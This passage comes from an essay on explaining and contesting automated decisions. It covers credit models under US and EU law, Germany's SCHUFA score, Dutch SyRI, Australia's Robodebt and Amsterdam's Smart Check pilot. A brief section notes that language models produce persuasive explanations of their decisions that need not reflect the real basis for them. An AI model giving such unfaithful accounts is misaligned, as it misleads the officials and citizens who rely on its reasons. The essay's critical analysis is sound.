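American lenders have owed refused applicants reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) how this duty applies to opaque models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. They couldn't just say that an applicant had failed to meet their own standard. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) concludes that a lender could break the law just by using a model whose refusals it can't explain. The CFPB later issued another circular about lenders that pick their reasons from its sample forms.

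The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, 2026). The Act hasn't changed, so lenders still have to state specific reasons. But the agency no longer says officially that complexity doesn't excuse them from doing so, and it has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. An applicant who gets a vague reason may have to pursue the lender without the agency's help.

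Bank supervisors check models for a different purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. It says banks should have independent experts challenge their models, compare predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring models in use. The same applies to models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. When experts can't easily judge a model from its theory, the guidance suggests measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models, but it doesn't call for the model itself to be readable.

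The guidance is also weak. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsound practices. It is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Another of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

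Even strict supervision of this kind would do little to help an individual applicant who was refused. A bank checks its model by comparing predictions with repayments, so the checks leave out everyone it refused. A model can also pass all its tests while the bank uses the wrong debt figure for one person.

### Getting a loan next time or contesting this refusal

Researchers who study explanations have mostly tried to help people get a different result in future, which they call recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that this leaves out people who should not have been refused. Recourse treats the refusal as correct and suggests what the person could change, while someone who contests a decision claims that it was wrong from the start.

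A refusal can be wrong in two ways. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it makes a mistake whenever it refuses someone who would have done so. Nobody can know this on the day of the decision, so the bank settles for a rule about probabilities and approves a loan if

p(x) > τ

where x is the truth about the applicant's debts, income and other features, p(x) is the real chance that people with those features repay, and τ is the cut-off. In practice the bank has only a model's estimate of that chance, and it has only the features in its records. If either is inaccurate, it may refuse someone who qualifies under its own rule.

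Freiesleben and colleagues focus on this second kind of mistake because an applicant can point it out without asking the bank to change its aims or its cut-off. They accept that people can also contest a decision on ethical grounds, for instance because an accurate model discriminates against them.

### Errors somewhere near the applicant

Many people assume that explanations help applicants contest decisions by revealing when a model behaves absurdly. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this on a well-known set of 1,000 German loans. They trained a large decision tree and found the refused applicant whose result would change most easily, who had asked to borrow 1,344. A counterfactual explanation showed that the model would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME also indicated that a larger loan would count in the applicant's favour.

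It makes little sense that asking for 38 more should turn a refusal into an approval, but the refusal may still be right. Perhaps the bank should refuse both requests, and the model's mistake is that it would approve the larger one.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even if the applicant's common sense is right, a conflict between it and one of these explanations shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar. Their counterexamples use a model that estimates risky applicants' chance of repayment at twice its true value. Suppose the bank lends only when the estimate is at least 50%. If an applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40% and the bank rightly refuses. If a very similar applicant's true chance is 26%, the model estimates 52% and the bank lends. The refused applicant may feel cheated on learning how small the difference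 was, but the bank's mistake was lending to the other person.

The loan of 1,344 is an extreme example, which the researchers chose from all the refusals. The tree was also right only 68% of the time, whereas approving everyone would have been right for 70% of the loans in the dataset. A better model would have fewer such oddities, but most models have some, so finding one is little help in judging a particular refusal.

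The argument also applies to readable models. Decision trees are readable, though this one was up to 16 questions deep. An applicant who followed every question would find the strange split at around 1,382 but still not know on which side of it the model was wrong. A faithful account of the calculation can help the applicant start looking for a mistake, but they need other evidence to get the decision reversed.

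### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards: wrong data about the applicant, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts the model left out.

Wrong data make the clearest case. Suppose a woman asks a bank for £10,000. The bank lends to people whose predicted chance of repaying is above 60%, and the model gives her 58%. The bank's records show £9,000 of debt, but £5,000 of this is a car loan that she has already repaid. When the bank corrects her debt to £4,000 and runs the same model again, the prediction is 66%:

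58% (recorded debt) < 60% (cut-off) < 66% (correct debt)

The bank should now approve the loan. It could object that the 66% may be inaccurate, but then it would have just as much reason to doubt the 58% it used to refuse her. She needs both the corrected debt and the new prediction. If the correction had raised her chance only to 59%, the refusal would have stood even though the record was wrong. Glenn Rodriguez had this problem with his COMPAS score, because he could show that there was an error but not how much it had changed the score.

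A counterfactual explanation would have given her something else. If every pound of debt counts equally, £1,500 less debt would have raised her chance to 60.4%. Here is what she could do with different pieces of information:

| What the bank tells her | What she can do |
|---|---|
| She would have got a loan of £9,000 | Borrow less than she needs |
| She would have got the loan with £1,500 less debt | Pay off £1,500, though she already owes less than the model requires |
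| The main reason was the amount of her debt | Look for a mistake, if she can find out what the bank recorded |
| The bank recorded £9,000 of debt | Prove that she has repaid the car loan |
| With £4,000 of debt, her chance is 66% | Ask the bank to reverse its decision |

Both counterfactuals are true of the bank's model, but the search for them treats the recorded data as correct. The one about the size of the loan even draws her attention away from the mistake. A specific reason of the American kind would point her to the right part of her record if the bank had a faithful way of picking the main reason. That condition is hard to meet, since the common methods often disagree.

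An explanation that the CJEU might accept could therefore be almost useless to her. The GDPR separately gives people the right, which the court noted, to see their own data and check that it is correct. That right would help her more, because she could find the car loan and would then only need the bank to rerun the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues would go further and let applicants test the model themselves on a limited number of alternative inputs, though they acknowledge that this could expose company secrets. A bank could reduce the risk by testing only corrections that the applicant can document. It can test a corrected data error this way even if the model is opaque. The main advantage of a readable model in this case is that the applicant doesn't have to ask the bank to run the test.

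Disagreement between models is weaker evidence. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally accurate models, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If approval is right, 60 models are wrong about this person, and if refusal is right, 40 are. Whatever the truth, a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

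Freiesleben and colleagues think this gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used. But the formula describes the risk in picking a model and doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. If the applicant is too risky, all 60 refusals are correct. The split is a strong reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to grant the loan. Agreement among the models also proves little, since all 100 would have used the wrong figure for the car loan.

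An applicant can also offer facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, using extra information never increases the average number of wrong decisions. Real banks don't have a prediction ready for every document an applicant might bring, so the applicant has to persuade an employee. Applicants also choose which facts to bring, and a bank would be unwise to assume that the facts they leave out are equally favorable. Some applicants who are wrongly refused have no evidence to offer. In one of the paper's examples, everything suggests that the applicant won't repay, but the applicant later wins the lottery and repays the loan.

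Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to all of this. They base the claim to bring new facts on the right to give one's own view. They base the claim to see records and information about disagreement between models on the lender's duty to correct data and reduce errors. This is a reasonable reading, but the CJEU didn't go that far in CK's case. A bank may also not want to pay for training many models and answering every letter when the loan is small. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. They leave open what should happen when a lender has no interest in finding its mistakes.

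### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks explaining a model's calculation gives refused applicants the wrong kind of explanation. Lawyers distinguish between how a judge reached a decision and the reasons that justify it, and they don't expect a ruling to describe the judge's brain activity. A court also can't justify a ruling just by citing an expert's opinion, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit bureau to the same standard. The bank would have to set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

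Part of Górski's evidence comes from earlier experiments in which lawyers saw documents where explanation software had marked the passages that most affected a model's output. The lawyers weren't sure how to interpret the markings. Software developers had designed these methods for their own use in finding faults and improving models, so it isn't surprising that other people struggle with the results.

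In the car loan case, the bank would give a good justification if it said that it turns down people whose debts are too high for their income, and that it counted £9,000 of debt. The woman could then dispute the figure or argue that the rule is unreasonable for someone in her position. This justification would be more useful to her than learning that she could have borrowed £9,000.

But Górski goes too far in also saying that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to the applicant. CK could have made little use of a page of algebra, but the woman with the car loan wins her case with three numbers. A sound justification can also hide the real cause of a refusal, such as her postcode. The CJEU insists on the principles "actually applied", which would count against such a justification. The bank therefore needs a faithful account of what its model used before it can argue that those factors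 justify a refusal.

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them. This would make justifications cheap enough to provide for small loans, but it would also make convincing letters for wrong refusals easy to produce. People shown only an argument for an answer have tended to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

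### SCHUFA's readable score

Germany is trying out a readable credit score on a national scale. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. SCHUFA's new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. Someone with no defaults or similar payment problems gets 264 points for that. The older method used about 250 pieces of data, according to PwC Legal. People can look up their data for free, and SCHUFA says they will be able to work out their score without knowing statistics.

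This probably meets the CJEU's standard for explaining a score, because the court objected to complex formulas and this one only adds twelve numbers. The score would also help someone contest a mistake. A person with a default wrongly on file could see roughly how much it had hurt their score.

Explaining a refusal is harder, because the lender may not have used the new score. According to SCHUFA, only about 25% of the companies that bought the older scores use the new one, and eight of the 100 largest customers do. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch, and SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028 to do so. In the meantime, someone could study their twelve criteria to understand a refusal that depended on an older, opaque score. Even a bank that has switched combines the score with other data.

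Consumer advice centres collected complaints about the new score between March and May 2026. vzbv warns that these are selected cases, so they can't be used to judge how common the problems are. Some people said that their rating had fallen although their finances hadn't changed, and that SCHUFA answered their questions with general remarks. The change of scale may explain some of this, since an old score of 98.5% doesn't become 985 points on the new scale. Another person tried to correct SCHUFA's record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate, at the person's expense, and didn't say where the wrong date had come from. People can see from a readable score how many points such an error loses them, but that doesn't make the error easier to correct.

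Other people understood the criteria but objected to them. After learning that moving house can lower the score, one asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old complained that short contracts and a short credit history are normal at that age and don't make someone unreliable. SCHUFA can't answer these objections with the points alone. It would need to show that people who have recently moved repay less often, and then argue that counting this against them is fair, which is the kind of justification Górski wants.

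One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of only 695. Checking that his score was added up correctly wouldn't help him. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his savings are relevant evidence from outside the score, and he needs a bank willing to look at his account.

Since November 2026 Germany has also had its first comprehensive law on scoring, which sets requirements for transparency and for the data companies may use. vzbv expects the law to strengthen consumers' rights, but still asks how people will find out what effect a score had on a particular loan or phone contract.

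## Government: whether a readable model is enough

People who need welfare benefits can't apply elsewhere, as they could if a bank turned them down. The state can also collect a debt it claims they owe by cutting later payments or taking a tax refund. A public body must therefore do more than reach the correct result. It needs legal authority for its actions and reasons that a court or tribunal can review, and someone in office must answer to the people affected for how the system works.

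A decision can be correct and still break these duties. Suppose a caseworker stops a man's benefit on a hunch, and the man later turns out to have hidden savings. The decision was right, but the caseworker had no evidence for it and the man had nothing to reply to. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), called it fundamental that a debt must have "a proper basis in law" before the state demands payment.

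### The argument from public reason

The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so the state should use its power only on terms that all of them could reasonably accept. He called the shared reasons that meet this test public reason. This counts against opaque models because people can't judge whether terms are acceptable if nobody can tell them what the terms are. The philosopher Seth Lazar argued in 2024 that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those in power are using it legitimately. On this view, officials owe an explanation to the public as well as to the person who lost a benefit.

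One reply is that Rawls applied public reason mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, not to every step a government office takes. Drivers accept police breath tests although few could explain the device. A parliament could openly debate an opaque model, publish its error rates and vote to use it. Citizens could then assess the reasons for that policy without following any single calculation. This argument roughly extends London's defence of tested medical models to the state.

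The reply works well when a model measures something the law has already defined, such as the alcohol in a driver's breath. It is weaker when the criteria for suspecting a claimant come from the model itself, because those criteria are then part of the policy, and parliament can't debate a rule that nobody has seen. But a readable model meets the demand only if people can see it and act on what they find.

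### SyRI and the right to private life

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* describes how it linked data from various government agencies to produce fraud-risk reports on people. In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence (see the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

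The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges, because it said people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The campaigners who brought the case believed that SyRI used deep learning, which the state denied, and the court could not tell who was right. SyRI may have been a short list of rules. Its opacity came from secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources, so a readable model would have been just as hidden.

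The court weighed the public interest in catching fraud against the intrusion into people's lives and found no fair balance between them. It concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", as quoted by Bouter (2020), who considers the victory a sham in practice. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the judges also saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against poorer people or immigrants. Without access to the model, nobody outside the government could check for such bias.

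The state has some reason for secrecy, since a fraudster who knew that a city investigates anyone with three registered addresses would register only two. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from a judge. European courts already examine trade secrets in private when a refused customer asks how a company scored her. The court ended SyRI because its safeguards were weak, and did not forbid governments to use opaque models. A system whose model the court could examine might have survived.

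### Robodebt, a rule anyone could follow

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits the government thought it had overpaid. It used no machine learning. A computer took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Take an invented student who earns $13,000 in half of the year's 26 fortnights, then claims benefits in the other half and truthfully reports no income. Suppose that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The computer would calculate

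average income = 13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $2,600

The student owes nothing. Averaging income works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits work irregularly. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme explains that averaging was especially unsuited to students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

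People who couldn't explain the difference, perhaps because they no longer had payslips from years earlier, got a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or about $4,070 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The rule's simplicity helped people find the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the department thought the law needed to change. By March, the proposal for cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that Scott Morrison, then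 Minister for Social Services, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had changed.

Tribunals then rejected averaging in case after case, but each could cancel only the debt under review. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme but let it continue. The inquiry thought they should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the start of 2017, almost three years before it ended.

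The people told they owed these debts often didn't know about the rule. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the government's letters didn't explain why or how a debt had arisen. The student in the example could have spotted the mistake in a minute if the letter had shown the division by 26.

The public learned the formula before it learned what officials had known. In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement, of $112 million, saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then made thousands of documents public, and lawyers used them to add a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their power. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million. It expects the last individual claims to be paid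 by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The government had expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from the one that began Robodebt. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) put Robodebt's net cost at $565 million, an estimate that predates the second settlement.

Advocates of readable models can fairly object that they never claimed a readable rule would be lawful. An opaque model would probably have made Robodebt worse, because the department's lawyers might not have seen the problem at all, so the case is a poor argument for black boxes. It is good evidence that people also need the power to act on a fault they can see.

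### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, when the Dutch state's use of such systems was becoming a scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

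In Amsterdam, caseworkers screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems more often.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model that does well on tables of data. The model used 15 features, including a person's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

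Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

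The model looks unfair to Dutch applicants on the measure in the second row, and to non-Dutch applicants on the others. The city decided to equalise the measure in the third row across groups, because it saw needless investigations as the harm and wanted every group to bear the same share of them.

Under that choice, the city could have met its standard while flagging blameless non-Dutch applicants more often than blameless Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were blameless, but only 40% of the non-Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the standard, but a blameless Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance. As with COMPAS, the city could not have learned which kind of equality to prefer by reading the model.

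To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made serious errors, and more weight to similar cases involving people with a Western nationality. For blameless applicants, it did the reverse. In tests, the model then wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

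In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also changed direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. In November the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and later explained that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

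The extra investigations have a likely cause. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If a model learns from data in which half the cases deserve investigation, and a share r of real ones do, a score of s means that the real chance is

1 / (1 + [(1 − s) / s] × [(1 − r) / r])

With s at 0.56 and r at 0.07, the chance is about 9%. This estimate is rough, because the caseworkers' 7% included mistakes. But it suggests the cut-off was far too low, and Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have raised it. Someone could have studied all 15 curves without noticing the problem, because it came from how the training cases differed from ordinary applicants.

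The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 82 of the women and 67 of the men. A model that treated both groups the same would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them entirely. If it did, the city could not compare the model's decisions with caseworkers' decisions during the pilot.

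Readability made it easier to explain individual flags and to discuss which features to use. But both the city and the journalists found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which they could also have done with an opaque model. The journalists could do this because Amsterdam, in a decision separate from its choice of model, gave them the model's code and ran their tests on the city's data.

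Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, also opposed the system. It persuaded the city to drop age from the model and use fewer features. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members understood the proposal well enough but objected to its purpose. The city went ahead, and the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. For anyone who accepts the argument from public reason, proceeding this way was a more serious failure than choosing a bad cut-off.

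Stopping the pilot was reasonable on those results, but it didn't give applicants a fair process. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. If the city had run the model alongside the caseworkers for that year but not acted on its flags, it would have learned which was fairer without investigating any additional applicants.

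### Language models in public offices

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types by what they allow officials and citizens to do. Hand-coded systems, such as Robodebt, follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems, such as Smart Check, learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect those rules. Black-box systems learn rules that even experts can't usefully inspect. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, are black boxes that a company trains for broad use and an agency then adapts. Agentic systems carry out a series of actions on their own. SyRI is hard to place because the state never disclosed enough about it.

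These distinctions matter because a lesson about one type of system may not apply to another. For instance, we can learn little from Robodebt about how a neural network will fail. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they had studied could support.

The biggest change with language models is that control moves from the agency to the model's developer. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it could reweight the data, test each version and give journalists the code. An agency that uses a company's language model usually can't inspect its training data or design, and may be tempted to rely on the company's general test results. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners with local rules, but hadn't tested it enough on those rules. The chatbot wrongly told employers that they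 could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agency can avoid some of this dependence by running a model with public weights on its own computers, but it still won't have chosen the training data.

A language model will also generate an explanation of its decision if an official asks for one. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations can be persuasive without reflecting the real basis of the decision, which matches the results of the experiments with planted hints. A public body may be especially tempted to use these explanations because it has a legal duty to give reasons.

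With an agentic system, it may be hard to say when anyone made a decision. One that handles housing benefit, for example, might find a gap in a claimant's file, write to an old address to ask for a payslip, wait 14 days and close the claim. Each step could follow procedure without any official having judged that the claimant wasn't entitled to help. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that governments will need to monitor such systems as they run and be able to interrupt them, because checking finished decisions comes too late.

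These systems could also help claimants a lot. An AI agent working for a citizen could find the right benefit and fill in the forms, although too many automated claims might overwhelm the office that receives them. Estonia is upgrading its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, to look up information across government systems, and hopes the chatbot will eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies.

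### Registers, assessments and appeals

European data-protection law and the AI Act give people some rights against automated decisions by public bodies, as they do against lenders. Governments have also added safeguards, such as public registers. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, describes the data the model used and the staff who had to check its flags before anyone decided on an application. SyRI's subjects never received this much information.

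The entry is less useful for finding out whether Smart Check worked. It correctly marks the tool as out of use. But after its latest update, in September 2025, it still described the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and fairer to almost every group, and it gave no results from the pilot. In another entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam classed a face-comparison tool as "impactful" and in use but left the impact assessment field blank. Somebody needs to check a register that relies on agencies to report their own failures.

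Impact assessments, in which an agency examines a system's likely effects on people before using it, have a mixed record too. Smart Check went through assessments of data protection, human rights and AI risks, and the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it. None of these reviews predicted the pilot's results. The city monitored the pilot for bias and accuracy, and stopped it when the model failed on both. That is one case, but it suggests that a live test that someone is ready to stop is more useful than another assessment on paper.

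Many of the Australians who appealed their Robodebt debts succeeded, but each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and about 433,000 people had debts. The inquiry therefore recommended that the department report important tribunal decisions to its most senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them, so that one person's successful appeal could help others. It also recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, published rules that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

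Some of its other recommendations addressed the cause of the scheme more directly. Under them, proposals for cabinet would have to state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. This would have made it much harder to leave out the 2014 warning. Changing the formula or explaining it better would not have had that effect.

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the Australian government agreed to consider a legal framework for automated decisions. Such a law would need to cover more than AI. As Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out, governments automated decisions long before they had AI, and a law limited to systems that learn from data would not have covered Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney expects the reforms to protect individual rights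 better, but calls their potential to address wider harms "untested" and thinks they do little about the structural causes.

Not every public use needs all this protection. Since July 2025 Amsterdam has used a tool to pick out qualifying requests for tax relief, and a member of staff always makes the final decision (Municipality of Amsterdam, *Discharge advice tool*). If staff properly read the requests that the tool doesn't pick, a mistake makes someone with a low income wait a few extra days. Either a readable model or an opaque one that has passed its tests is good enough for that.
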